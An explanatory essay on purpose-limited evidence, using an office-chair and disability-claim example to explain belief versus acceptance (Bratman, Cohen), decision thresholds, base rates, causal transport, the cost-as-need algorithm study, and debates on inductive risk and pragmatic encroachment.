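# Purpose-limited evidence: when a fact accepted for one decision may be used in another

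## What does it mean to accept a fact for a purpose?

Purpose-limited evidence is information that a person or institution may treat as true for one decision but not for another, or not without further checks. The idea has different names in different fields. A trial judge may let a jury consider evidence on one issue but tell it to ignore that evidence on another. Data protection law ties the use of personal information to the reason an organisation collected it. Philosophers of action distinguish what a person believes from what she takes for granted when making a particular plan. Computer programs that store facts and draw conclusions from them also raise the question of whether a fact stored for one purpose may be used for another, and AI assistants that keep notes about their users have made this question common.

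### The chair

Suppose an office employee tells her company's AI assistant that she has back trouble and would like a better chair. The assistant records what she said, orders the chair without asking for a doctor's letter, and keeps the record. This is reasonable because a chair costs a few hundred dollars, most people who make such a request are telling the truth, and the time and embarrassment involved in demanding medical proof would be worse than occasionally buying a chair for someone who doesn't have back trouble.

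Some months later, a manager asks the same assistant to rank staff for a posting at the warehouse, where the work involves lifting. Then the employee applies for disability insurance, and the benefits office asks the assistant to help decide her claim. The record about her back is relevant to both requests, but there are different reasons against using it in each.

She mentioned her back to get a chair, not as grounds for passing her over. If she had expected that use, she might have kept quiet and put up with the old chair. Her objection to the ranking would stand even if her file also held a scan and a surgeon's letter, so that nobody could reasonably question the claim. This is a *permission limit*, a reason not to reuse a fact, however well supported, because law, a promise or fairness forbids it.

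Permission is no obstacle with the insurance claim, because the employee filed it herself and wants the office to consider her back trouble. She may even have signed a form that opens every record the company holds. But the record contains only her own word. The payout could run to years of salary, and whoever decides the claim needs to know how bad the condition is, how long it will last and whether she can still work. Her statement that she has "back trouble" isn't enough to answer those questions. This is an *evidential limit*, a reason not to reuse a fact because its support is too weak or of the wrong kind for the new decision.

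Both limits can apply at once, but removing one does not remove the other. An unchecked remark would be a poor basis for the warehouse ranking even if she signed a consent form giving the manager the right to use it there. A doctor's letter would strengthen the claim but would not give the manager that right. Sometimes neither limit applies, so if she asks for a footrest next month, the assistant can rely on the old record.

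Some further terms make cases like these easier to describe. *Credence* is how probable someone takes a claim to be, as a number from 0 to 1. *Acceptance* is treating a claim as settled when making a particular decision, whether or not one fully believes it. The *purpose* is the decision or task for which someone collected or accepted the fact, and the *standard* is how strong the support for a claim must be before anyone accepts it for that decision. If the office manager's credence in the back trouble is 0.85, that is ample for a chair. The same 0.85 may fall short for the insurance claim, although neither her back nor the manager's opinion of it has changed. The standard has risen, mainly because a mistake would now cost more. (Some philosophers think that higher stakes can also change whether the manager *knows* about her back, which is a separate dispute.)

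A *transfer* is the use of a fact accepted for one decision as a premise in another. A *scope tag* is a record attached to a stored claim that states its purpose, standard, source and permitted uses. For the chair, the tag might list the employee's own statement as the source and choosing office furniture as the purpose. Under its standard, her word would be enough, and the permitted uses would be furniture and other changes to her workstation. Most stored facts have no scope tag.

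### Bratman's builder

This use of the word *acceptance* comes from a debate in philosophy around 1990. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action at Stanford, thought the usual view, that beliefs guide people in pursuing their intentions and desires, gave an incomplete account of that guidance. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another, even though the claim is relevant in both. The argument grew out of his theory of planning, which he sketches at the start of the version in his collected essays (Bratman, 1999). People have limited resources and need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves, so they settle on partial plans and fill them in as they go. They have to take some things for granted when they do this, and Bratman claims that what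 they take for granted is not simply the sum of what they believe.

One of his cases, retold in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022), concerns a construction project. Each subcontractor gives an estimated range of prices, and the person planning the project accepts that every job will cost the top of its range. To use invented figures, suppose the carpenter quotes 20,000 to 30,000 dollars, the plumber 10,000 to 14,000 and the electrician 5,000 to 8,000. In deciding whether she can afford to start, the planner takes the total to be 52,000. She does not believe it will be that high, because all three jobs would have to come in at their maximum. If a friend offered her a bet on the final bill, she would name something nearer 44,000. Planning on the higher figure is still sensible, because running out of money partway through the work is much worse than finishing with some left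 over.

Bratman drew four contrasts between belief and acceptance, and the building example illustrates all of them. What a person reasonably accepts can depend on the context, but what she reasonably believes does not. Belief aims at truth, while a person can have reasons to accept a claim that are not evidence for it. The planner's fear of running out of money is a reason to use the top figures, but it does not make carpenters any more likely to charge the maximum. Belief is also not normally under direct voluntary control. The planner can decide to use the top figures, but she could not decide to believe them in the same way.

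The fourth contrast bears most directly on transfer. It concerns what Bratman calls an ideal of agglomeration, which means roughly that a person's beliefs ought to fit together into one consistent picture. Acceptances from different contexts don't have to fit together this way. The bill cannot be both 52,000 and 44,000, but the planner has no conflict to resolve as long as each figure is used only for its own question. If someone copies both figures into one file without their contexts, the file will contradict itself.

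Belief should not vary in the same way because, as Soter says in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, it would be irrational, and psychologically very odd, to believe that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays. Beliefs do change, but Perry (2012), in *Rules, Reasons, and Acceptance*, explains that someone who now disbelieves what she believed yesterday has to regard yesterday's belief as mistaken, while someone who merely stops accepting a claim does not have to. The planner who turns from the budget to the bet has not changed her mind about anything. Some philosophers hold that belief is itself fragmented, so that different beliefs guide a person in different settings, though Soter does not take them to mean that anyone can choose which beliefs do so.

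Bratman also distinguished acceptance from mere supposition and mere pretence. Someone can suppose that the bill will come to 52,000, consider what would follow, and still plan on another number. Someone who pretends acts outwardly as though a claim were true but still bases her decisions on what she believes. The planner who accepts the figure uses it to decide whether to sign contracts. Lennertz similarly distinguishes acceptance from imagination, because acceptance brings a willingness to reason, decide and act as if the claim were true. That willingness limits what people can accept, since in most situations a person cannot plan on gravity not applying to her, even though she can easily imagine it.

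In another of Bratman's cases, which is closer to the chair example, a person may accept what a close friend says because of the friendship, although the evidence, including the friend's testimony, does not favour believing it. A company that takes chair requests on trust treats its whole staff in a similar way. Perry calls this *belief-independent* acceptance, because it does not lapse when belief does. If the office manager's credence in a particular request fell from 0.85 to 0.6, the company would still order the chair, because that is its policy. So "the company accepted that she has back trouble" is weak evidence about her back, and an insurer would learn more from it about the company's policy on chairs.

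### Cohen's policy of premises

L. Jonathan Cohen, a British philosopher, had drawn a similar distinction in 1989 and wrote a book about it, *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, belief is a disposition to feel that a claim is true when one attends to it. To accept a claim is "to have or adopt a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it, a definition from the book that Alston quotes in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*. One then uses the claim as a premise for reasoning and acting in some setting, whether or not it feels true. Cohen's standard example is a lawyer who accepts for professional purposes that her client is not guilty but does not believe it. Soter adds that the lawyer can accept it in the courtroom and stop accepting it at brunch with her friends.

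Cohen drew two more contrasts between belief and acceptance. Belief comes in degrees, from an inkling to certainty, while acceptance is all or nothing. Also, someone who accepts some premises and sees that a conclusion follows from them is committed to accepting the conclusion, whereas belief carries no such commitment. In the chair example, once "has back trouble" is on file as a premise, the 0.85 is no longer visible, and anything the assistant derives from the premise, such as "should not lift heavy boxes", looks just as settled.

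Cohen's and Bratman's accounts differ on the ordinary case in which people act on what they believe. On Cohen's account, as Soter reads it, a person accepts whatever she uses as a premise in practical reasoning, whether or not she also believes it. On Bratman's account, belief supplies the default background to all reasoning, and acceptance occurs when someone adjusts that background by adding a claim she does not believe or setting aside one she does.

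Cohen's and Bratman's accounts suggest different answers to how a restricted fact stays restricted. If Cohen is right, a fact plays no part in a decision until someone admits it as a premise, and keeping it out means not admitting it. If Bratman is right, whatever the manager believes about the employee's back is already influencing him when he sits down to rank his staff, and he has to work to exclude it. Soter sides with Bratman and argues that this is laborious. A person has to notice each point at which the belief would steer her thinking, block its effect and redirect her reasoning, and she is liable to fall back on the belief when she is distracted or busy with another demanding task. This predicts that even well-meaning people will sometimes let restricted facts influence their decisions, though the evidence for the mechanism is indirect, since it comes from research on how people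 regulate their emotions.

Courts still rely on people to keep what they believe separate from what they use to reach a decision. Perry cites model instructions for American federal juries that tell jurors to ignore completely anything the judge has ordered them to disregard. Jurors may have every reason to believe what they heard, but the instruction concerns what they use. It makes sense only if a verdict declares what jurors accept and not simply what they believe. Cohen poses the choice between these two views of a verdict directly in his book.

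Some philosophers see belief and acceptance as more closely related. Pascal Engel, in *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True*, agrees that they differ but argues that acceptance rests on belief and is therefore a species of it. Alston counts the readiness to use a claim as a premise as part of believing it, so someone who firmly believes a claim gains nothing by also accepting it. He also distinguishes acceptance from a working assumption, which he thinks involves a less positive attitude. For example, the captain of a football defence has to line up his players before he knows what the other side will do, and he can act on a guess without accepting it. A broader use of "acceptance" that covers both is more convenient for tracing what a decision rested on. All of these refinements are compatible with Bratman's main observation that a person can reasonably rely on a claim in one decision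 and decline to rely on it in the next.

### What an AI system accepts

The idea reached researchers in artificial intelligence early. Bratman's curriculum vitae (2015) lists an invited paper, "Context-Relative Acceptance", at an AI association's symposium on limited rationality in March 1989. Many programs of that period stored facts as explicit statements in a database. Today's assistants mostly run on *language models*, programs trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers train them further so that the continuations make useful replies, and the same program can then draft a letter, search a personnel file or rank candidates. A language model works on the text that the surrounding software gives it, such as the company's instructions, the user's message, documents and results from other programs. The model by itself carries nothing from that text into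 the next session.

*Persistent memory*, information that an AI assistant stores from one session and loads into later ones, fills this gap. In a simple version, the assistant writes a short note to a file, such as "user has back trouble", and the software pastes the note into the model's input when a later session begins or when a search of the file finds it. The note omits that nobody checked the statement and that the user made it to get a chair. During the insurance claim, the model cannot recover either fact from the note.

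Such a system *accepts* the claim if it has stored the claim and treats it as settled in later outputs. The system need not feel that the claim is true, which is what Cohen meant by belief, or choose to rely on it, as Bratman's planner chose her figures. People made any policy involved. The company decided that staff could have chairs on their word, and engineers decided what the assistant would write down. An outsider can test for acceptance in this sense by running the warehouse ranking many times with the note in memory and many times without it, then comparing where the employee ranks. If she reliably ranks lower when the note is present, the system has used it as a premise, even if no ranking mentions her back.

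## Why can a well-supported fact fail in a second decision?

The manager's credence of 0.85 was enough for the chair but perhaps not for the insurance claim, where a mistake would cost more. A short calculation gives the minimum credence each decision requires.

### Where the threshold comes from

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Someone who accepts the claim will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so her expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false acceptance). If she rejects it, she will be wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C(false rejection). Accepting is the cheaper choice when

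(1 − p) × C(false acceptance) < p × C(false rejection)

and solving for p gives

p > C(false acceptance) / [C(false acceptance) + C(false rejection)].

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is compared with the other. If buying an unneeded chair is about as bad as refusing one to somebody in pain, the ratio is 1:1 and the threshold is 0.5, so a probability of 0.85 is enough. If paying a false insurance claim is nine times as bad as turning down a genuine one, the ratio is 9:1 and the threshold is 0.9, so 0.85 is not enough. The insurer and the employee may well disagree about that ratio, and they would then disagree about whether to accept the claim even if they agreed on how likely it was to be true.

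Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule for programs that sort cases into classes. He writes that predicting a class means "acting as if" it were the true one, which is very close to acceptance. One of his examples is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, and approving a genuine one earns it 2%. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth 20 dollars because it may prevent more fraud, and refusing a genuine one costs 20 dollars because it annoys the customer. So the bank should approve a 50-dollar payment if it is at least 77% likely to be genuine, but a 1,000-dollar payment only if it is at least 96% likely. If both payments look 90% likely to be genuine, the bank should approve the 50-dollar one and refuse the 1,000-dollar one.

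Correct decisions often do some harm too, so the threshold for intervening depends on how much worse each mistake is than the correct decision. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* has a medical table that assigns 5 units of harm to an unneeded intervention, 0 to leaving a healthy patient alone, 95 to missing a disease and 15 to treating it. Missing the disease is therefore 80 units worse than treating it, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. With these values, a doctor should sometimes treat a patient for a disease that the patient very probably does not have. If someone later reads "treated for" that disease in such a patient's file and concludes that the patient had it, they will usually be wrong.

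### What the word "accepted" leaves out

Suppose an office has accepted many claims at a probability threshold of 0.5, and their probabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. A second office, with a threshold of 0.9, takes over the files. Only a fifth of the claims would meet the higher threshold, and if the files record only that each claim was accepted, the second office cannot tell which claims those are.

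If wrongly refusing a claim loses one unit, wrongly accepting one loses nine. The claims in the files are true 75% of the time on average. If the second office accepts them all, it loses an average of 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 units per claim. If it refuses them all, it loses 0.75. With the original probabilities, it could accept the top fifth and refuse the rest, and lose 0.65. Treating the first office's acceptances as its own is therefore by far the worst option. With this particular spread of probabilities, having them saves only 0.1 units per claim compared with refusing everything.

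Rejections, by contrast, can fail when reused under a laxer standard. An office with a threshold of 0.9 will reject a claim that is 0.89 likely, but an office with a threshold of 0.5 ought to accept it. Other things being equal, an acceptance can therefore be reused safely under a laxer standard, and a rejection under a stricter one. Courts that apply different standards of proof face the same asymmetry.

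The statistician David Blackwell worked out why, in general, evidence can serve decisions that a verdict cannot. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell 1951) defines an "experiment" as any procedure whose results depend on the true state of the world, so a medical examination or an interview would count. One experiment is *sufficient* for another if someone who has its result could produce a result of the other kind without learning anything more about the truth, for example by merging categories or tossing coins. That person can therefore copy any strategy open to someone who has only the other result, and so can do at least as well on average, whatever the consequences of each choice. An office that has the evidence can work out the verdict by comparing the probability with a threshold, so the evidence is sufficient for the verdict.

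Once a detailed report has been simplified, the lost detail normally can't be recovered. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has a small numerical example that can be read as a medical report with three grades. If the claim is true, the report comes out "strong" 60% of the time, "unclear" 30% and "weak" 10%. If the claim is false, the figures for strong and weak are swapped. For someone who starts at even odds, a strong report raises the probability to 86%, an unclear one leaves it at 50% and a weak one lowers it to 14%. Suppose a clerk then reduces each report to "yes" or "no", tossing a coin for the unclear ones. A "yes" raises the probability only to 75%. If a decision has a threshold of 80%, a strong report would have met it, but a "yes" does not, even when the original report was strong.

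Blackwell also proved the converse for two possible states, which covers any claim that is either true or false: if one experiment is at least as good as another for every possible decision, it is sufficient for the other. So if nobody could rebuild the evidence from the verdict, the verdict is worse than the evidence for at least one decision.

An office does not have to keep every document. Blackwell showed that the probabilities someone derives from data can replace the data. For later decisions about whether the employee has back trouble, a stored probability of 0.85 would do as well as the conversation with her. But the benefits office cannot learn from that number how bad the condition is. It might learn this from the conversation, in which she may have mentioned that she still plays tennis. An office that cannot predict later questions therefore has an evidential reason to keep the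 original evidence, though it may also have good privacy reasons to delete it.

### A positive test in two places

Even the probability can be wrong elsewhere, because it depends partly on how common the condition was where the evidence came from. For example, a test might correctly identify 99% of ill people (its sensitivity) and 98% of healthy people (its specificity). A clinic where 10% of patients have the disease tests 100,000 people, and so does a screening programme in a population where 0.1% have it.

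| | Clinic (10% ill) | Screening (0.1% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people who test positive | 9,900 | 99 |
| Healthy people who test positive | 1,800 | 1,998 |
| Share of positives who are ill | about 85% | about 5% |

In both the clinic and the screening programme, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.99 / 0.02, or 49.5. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 5.5:1 in the clinic, but from 1:999 to only about 1:20 in the screening programme. A doctor who learned in the clinic that a positive result usually means disease, and assumed the same in the screening programme, would be wrong for about 19 in 20 positive results there.

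Elkan proved a formula that corrects for this. In odds form, it divides the old odds by the base-rate odds in the old population and multiplies the result by the base-rate odds in the new one. For a move from the clinic to the screening programme, this means dividing 5.5 by 111, which gives the right answer of about 5%. It requires the old base rate as well as the old probability, so a note containing only "positive, 85%" is not enough. The formula also assumes that nothing else has changed. If the clinic's patients mostly had advanced disease, and the test misses more of the early cases that screening is meant to find, the corrected figure will still be too high.

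False claims may be more common in disability insurance than in requests for office chairs, because more money is at stake. The insurer would then have to start from a lower base rate of true claims than the office manager did. But because the employee had only a chair to gain when she made her old remark, it is in that respect better evidence than what she writes on the claim form.

### When cost stood in for need

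Sometimes the number is right and the population is the same, but the second decision needs a different fact. In one large American case, health systems use a commercial algorithm to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. The programmes are meant for the patients who need the most care, but the algorithm predicts how much each patient will cost.

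*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with what happened to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so an auditor who checked only the costs would have found very little wrong.

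At the same score, however, Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses may depend on who gets to see a doctor, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. Black patients had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia than White patients with the same score. This happened because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients, who generated 1,801 dollars less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues mention several likely causes, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The algorithm did not use race as an input,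 but its forecasts still reflected the difference in spending because they were accurate.

To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Raising the cut-off would not have fixed the problem, because it would still have selected patients by expected cost rather than by how ill they were. Doctors could look at further information before enrolling a patient, but they corrected only a little of the problem. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

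The researchers remedied the problem by changing the outcome being predicted. They trained three new algorithms in the same way on different outcomes, and the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. It worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

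This is unusually good evidence of a transfer failure because the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. A hospital that had stored only the scores could not have noticed the failure. Unlike in the chair case, nobody had collected the scores for an unrelated purpose. The people who built and bought the algorithm thought cost was a reasonable measure of need, and for many patients it was.

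### Ten facts at once

A decision that rests on many accepted facts can go wrong even when accepting each one was reasonable. Suppose a company checks ten facts about an employee before sending her abroad, such as her licence, language certificate and vaccinations, and accepts each as 90% likely to be true. If the ten are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so at least one is more likely than not to be false. To be 90% sure of the whole list, the company would need to be about 99% sure of each item.

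Cohen's account of acceptance commits someone who accepts ten claims, each above her probability threshold, to accepting their conjunction, even when it is far below that threshold. This problem is easy to miss in a database because each entry looks fine when checked separately.

The 35% figure depends heavily on the ten claims being independent. If the claims are always either all true or all false, the probability that all are true is still 0.9. If their errors never coincide, so that exactly one of the ten is always false, that probability is zero. The number of claims matters less for some decisions than for others. A company that needs only one of ten emergency contacts to be correct faces almost no risk.

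Counting the same evidence twice is a related mistake, and it makes a claim look stronger than it is. Suppose the manager started at even odds and the employee's remark raised his probability to 0.85, which is odds of 17 to 3. Someone then copies the remark into a second file. If the insurer mistakes the two entries for independent reports, it will count the remark twice and arrive at odds of 289 to 9, or 0.97. That is above the insurer's threshold of 0.9, although nobody has learned anything new about her back. Noting the source on each copy would have prevented the mistake.

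### From Los Angeles to New York

The remaining problem concerns claims about what an action will cause. A trial may establish that a treatment works for the people who took part, while the second decision is about other people. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use the example of a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to apply in New York, where the population is older. If the effect of the treatment depends on age, the average from Los Angeles will be wrong for New York. But the results for each age group may still be usable, and then the *transport formula* gives the answer:

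P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), adding up over the age groups z.

The asterisk marks New York, y is the outcome, and do(x) means giving people the treatment rather than observing those who choose it. The formula averages the Los Angeles trial's results for each age group, weighting each group by its share of New York's population.

In an invented example, half of all patients recover without the treatment, while with it 60% of younger patients and 40% of older ones recover. If 80% of people in Los Angeles are younger, the recovery rate in the trial there is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%, and the treatment looks worthwhile. If only 30% of people in New York are younger, the rate there is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%, and the treatment does more harm than good. The finding that the treatment helps is correct for Los Angeles, but more data from there would not make it correct for New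 York.

The formula is valid only if people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim express such assumptions in a *selection diagram*, which has arrows from causes to effects and an extra marker on each mechanism that might differ between the populations. The diagram for this example has a marker on age but none on the outcome. Leaving the outcome unmarked is a substantive assumption, and the person who draws the diagram has to defend it from what she knows about the treatment.

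Statistics alone cannot show whether the Los Angeles average needs adjusting for New York. Suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age, and that proficiency is correlated with age but has no effect on recovery. New Yorkers might have different scores because they learn the language younger, even though the two cities have the same mix of ages. The Los Angeles average would then apply as it stands, and adjusting it would introduce an error. But the scores might also differ because New Yorkers are older, in which case the average may need adjusting. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the recorded data can be identical in the two cases. The formula also fails if z is something the treatment itself changes, such as a patient's cholesterol level, because the treatment then moves people from one group to another.

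### When transfer is safe

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that writers on this subject mostly list "threats", or things that can go wrong, and rarely state the assumptions that would justify a transfer. They think this is partly because writers look prudent when they warn about threats but invite criticism when they state an assumption explicitly.

The simplest rule for reusing a stored fact allows it in a second decision about the same claim and the same person, if the threshold is no higher than the first and no relevant news has emerged in between. In that case, it is enough to know that the fact was accepted. The employee's request for a footrest meets these conditions, as do many everyday uses of old records.

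If the threshold is higher, the decision maker needs an accurate probability. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, in the guide to the machine-learning library scikit-learn, notes that the threshold can in theory be set directly from the costs if the model is calibrated and the data set is large and representative. In a calibrated model, about 85% of the claims given a probability of 0.85 are true. Elkan likewise recommends estimating probabilities first and then bringing in the costs, so that the same estimate can serve several decisions. He also warns that some common methods give probabilities much too close to 0 or 1, even when they rank the cases correctly. A stored 0.95 that should be 0.8 would do no harm in the decision about the chair, but it would wrongly pass the insurer's threshold.

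A wide margin over the threshold protects against small errors of this kind, but less so against a change of population. A probability of 0.999 from the clinic, where one patient in ten was ill, drops to 0.9 in the screening programme, where one person in a thousand was ill.

A decision-maker can also check again before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probability thresholds for a doctor who can order a test. She should neither test nor treat below the lower one, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. The same reasoning explains why the company asked for no doctor's letter when it bought the chair. If an unneeded chair and a wrongly refused one each cost 300 dollars, then at a credence of 0.85, taking the employee's word has an expected cost of 0.15 × 300, or 45 dollars. Even a letter that settled the question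 for certain would not be worth more than 45 dollars in fees, time and embarrassment. For the insurance claim, suppose that a wrongful refusal costs 10,000 dollars and a wrongful payout costs 90,000. At the same credence, refusing is the better immediate choice, but it has an expected cost of 8,500 dollars, and almost any doctor's letter costs less than that.

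## Does what counts as established depend on the stakes?

The chair office and the insurer can each consider a claim's probability together with how bad a mistake would be for their own decision. But if one person gathers the evidence and enters the result in a file that both offices use, she could either weigh the stakes herself and enter "has back trouble", or enter a probability and leave the stakes to the offices. Philosophers of science have argued about this choice since the 1950s, and philosophers of knowledge have since asked whether the stakes even affect who *knows* the claim.

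### Poison and belt buckles

No evidence proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be ethically. People want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Someone who uses a statistical test at the 5% level makes the same kind of decision, because they have to judge it tolerable that the test will wrongly report an effect in about one in twenty cases where there is none. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that their first bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question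 in that form.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgments rather than hide this risk or leave it to intuition. On his model, a shared file would therefore contain accepted claims, each with a note of how the researcher had weighed the possible mistakes.

Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, doubts that scientists can write such notes. He imagines a pedestrian who asks an expert whether he can cross the road before a truck arrives. To answer yes or no, the expert has to combine an estimate of the truck's arrival time with a view of how bad being hit would be compared with how good getting across would be. Afterwards the expert may be unable to say how much each contributed to the answer. A scientific model involves many such judgments, including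 what to simplify and which observations to trust. Winsberg concludes that nobody can in practice record the values behind a result and pass them on with it. This is a serious problem for a model of an epidemic. The chair is an easier case, because the company made one decision with two obvious ways of going wrong, and it could record that it treated them as equally bad.

### Jeffrey's vaccine

Rudner took his examples from factory quality control, where the product's use is known. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that a hypothesis has no single fixed use. Suppose a sample from a lot of polio vaccine proves free of active virus, which gives some probability that the whole lot is safe. That probability might be high enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children. A scientist therefore cannot work out how much harm would follow from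 wrongly accepting "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" until she knows who will receive it. For a scientific law she cannot work this out at all, because people will rely on the law in many different decisions, and the consequences of a mistake will vary greatly among them.

Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses. The physician and the veterinarian should then each weigh the consequences of error in their own case. He allowed that a scientist could instead make a separate decision for each of them. On his view, the shared file would record a 0.85 probability of back trouble, with no verdict.

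Rudner had already considered this proposal in 1953. He argued that to determine that a probability is 0.85 is just to accept the hypothesis that it is 0.85, so scientists must still make a value judgment when they assign the probability. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses, but he counted Rudner's objection among the weightiest against his view. He also admitted that his picture bears no resemblance to science as most people know it. Textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws without assigning them a probability.

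Jeffrey's answer is more convincing for a person's state of mind than for a file. A scientist can be fairly confident of something without having a view on exactly how confident she is. But a file contains the entry 0.85 because somebody stopped collecting evidence, chose a way to turn it into a number and decided that the number was good enough to store. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion partly by examining the form in which advisers must report their results. If a minister wants a word such as "likely" and the probability is close to the boundary between two words, the adviser has to decide which error would be worse.

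Even so, the value judgment in a stored probability usually causes less harm than the one in a stored verdict, because an insurer can add a margin for error to a probability but not to a "yes".

### Levi's cognitive costs

The philosopher Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but denied that ethical or economic considerations have to determine which ones. His first point, as Audi (1982) explains in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, was that someone can accept a hypothesis without any practical aim, and so without choosing to act on it. In Audi's version of Rudner's drug example, a scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic, yet plan further tests and oppose putting it into general use. She might still take it herself if her life depended on it. Audi thinks Rudner conflated how well the evidence confirms a hypothesis with whether the hypothesis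 is acceptable. Judging acceptability does require a standard, but scientists may have adopted one in advance for reasons unrelated to ethics.

Levi proposed such a standard in his book *Gambling with Truth* (1967). Seidenfeld, in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, describes it as a trade-off between two aims of inquiry, avoiding error and gaining information. Someone who never commits to an answer avoids error but learns nothing. Under Levi's rule, an inquirer facing a question with k possible answers rejects every answer whose probability is below b/k, where b is an *index of boldness* between 0 and 1, and accepts that the truth is among the rest.

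For example, suppose a doctor asks what is causing the employee's pain, and her probabilities are 0.58 for a muscle strain, 0.32 for a slipped disc and 0.10 for anything else. If her boldness is 0.9, the cut-off is 0.9 / 3 = 0.3, so she rejects "anything else" and accepts "a strain or a disc". If she had asked only whether the cause was a strain, the cut-off would have been 0.9 / 2 = 0.45. She would have rejected "not a strain", which has a probability of 0.42, and accepted that it was a strain. Her evidence and boldness are the same in both cases, and neither calculation includes money or medical risk.

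So even when someone accepts a claim without regard to practical consequences, what she accepts depends on the question that prompted it. A file built on Levi's rule would have to store the question and the boldness with each answer, since an insurer who found only "muscle strain" could not tell that its probability was 0.58. Leaving these out would matter more on Levi's later account of belief. Seidenfeld explains that someone who fully believes a claim in Levi's sense no longer treats its falsehood as a serious possibility in any decision, practical or scientific, although she may later find reason to reopen the question. A doctor who knew that her answer would later settle insurance claims would therefore have good reason to be less bold, and the practical consequences that Levi wanted to exclude would then affect her choice of b.

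### Two customers at the bank

In ordinary life, people who consult each other usually ask whether someone knows something rather than how probable it is. *Pragmatic encroachment* is the view that whether a person knows something depends partly on what is at stake for her, not only on her evidence and whether the claim is true. Jason Stanley defended a version of it in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), and Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defended another in *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* (2009).

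The usual example involves two bank customers, called Lowry and Hugh in *Acquittal from Knowledge Laundering* (Piñeros Glasscock 2021). Each has a cheque to deposit on a Friday afternoon and sees a long queue. Each remembers that the bank was open last Saturday and correctly concludes that it will be open tomorrow. Lowry has plenty of money in her account, but Hugh's school will expel him if his cheque isn't deposited by tomorrow. Many people judge that Lowry knows the bank will be open and that Hugh does not, even though they have the same evidence.

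Suppose queuing costs each of them 10 dollars in time, and if the bank turns out to be closed on Saturday, Lowry loses 20 dollars and Hugh loses 50,000. Lowry should leave and come back if the bank is more than 50% likely to open, but Hugh should do so only if it is more than 99.98% likely. The argument for pragmatic encroachment adds the principle that someone who knows something may rely on it in deciding what to do. Hugh may not rely on the bank being open, so by this principle he does not know that it will be. Lowry may rely on it, and nothing else prevents her from knowing it.

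Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, argues against the principle. If she is right, Hugh can know that the bank will be open and still be foolish not to queue. The intuition about the two customers is also hard to interpret. Schaffer and Knobe (2012) point out that the low-stakes and high-stakes stories in this debate differ in more than the stakes, so rival theories can each explain people's reactions. In many versions, only the high-stakes customer hears someone mention that banks sometimes change their hours. Supporters of *contextualism* think that the word "know" expresses a stricter standard in some conversations than in others, depending on the speaker and not on the person she is talking about.

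The relevant factor may be the odds rather than the stakes. Weatherson (2024) says in *Knowledge* that he knows what he had for breakfast but would not bet on it at a billion to one. He holds that people lose knowledge when they face long odds, and often when they could easily check first. The odds are nearly always long when the stakes are high, but they can also be long when the stakes are low. This view fits the threshold formula, in which only the ratio of the costs matters.

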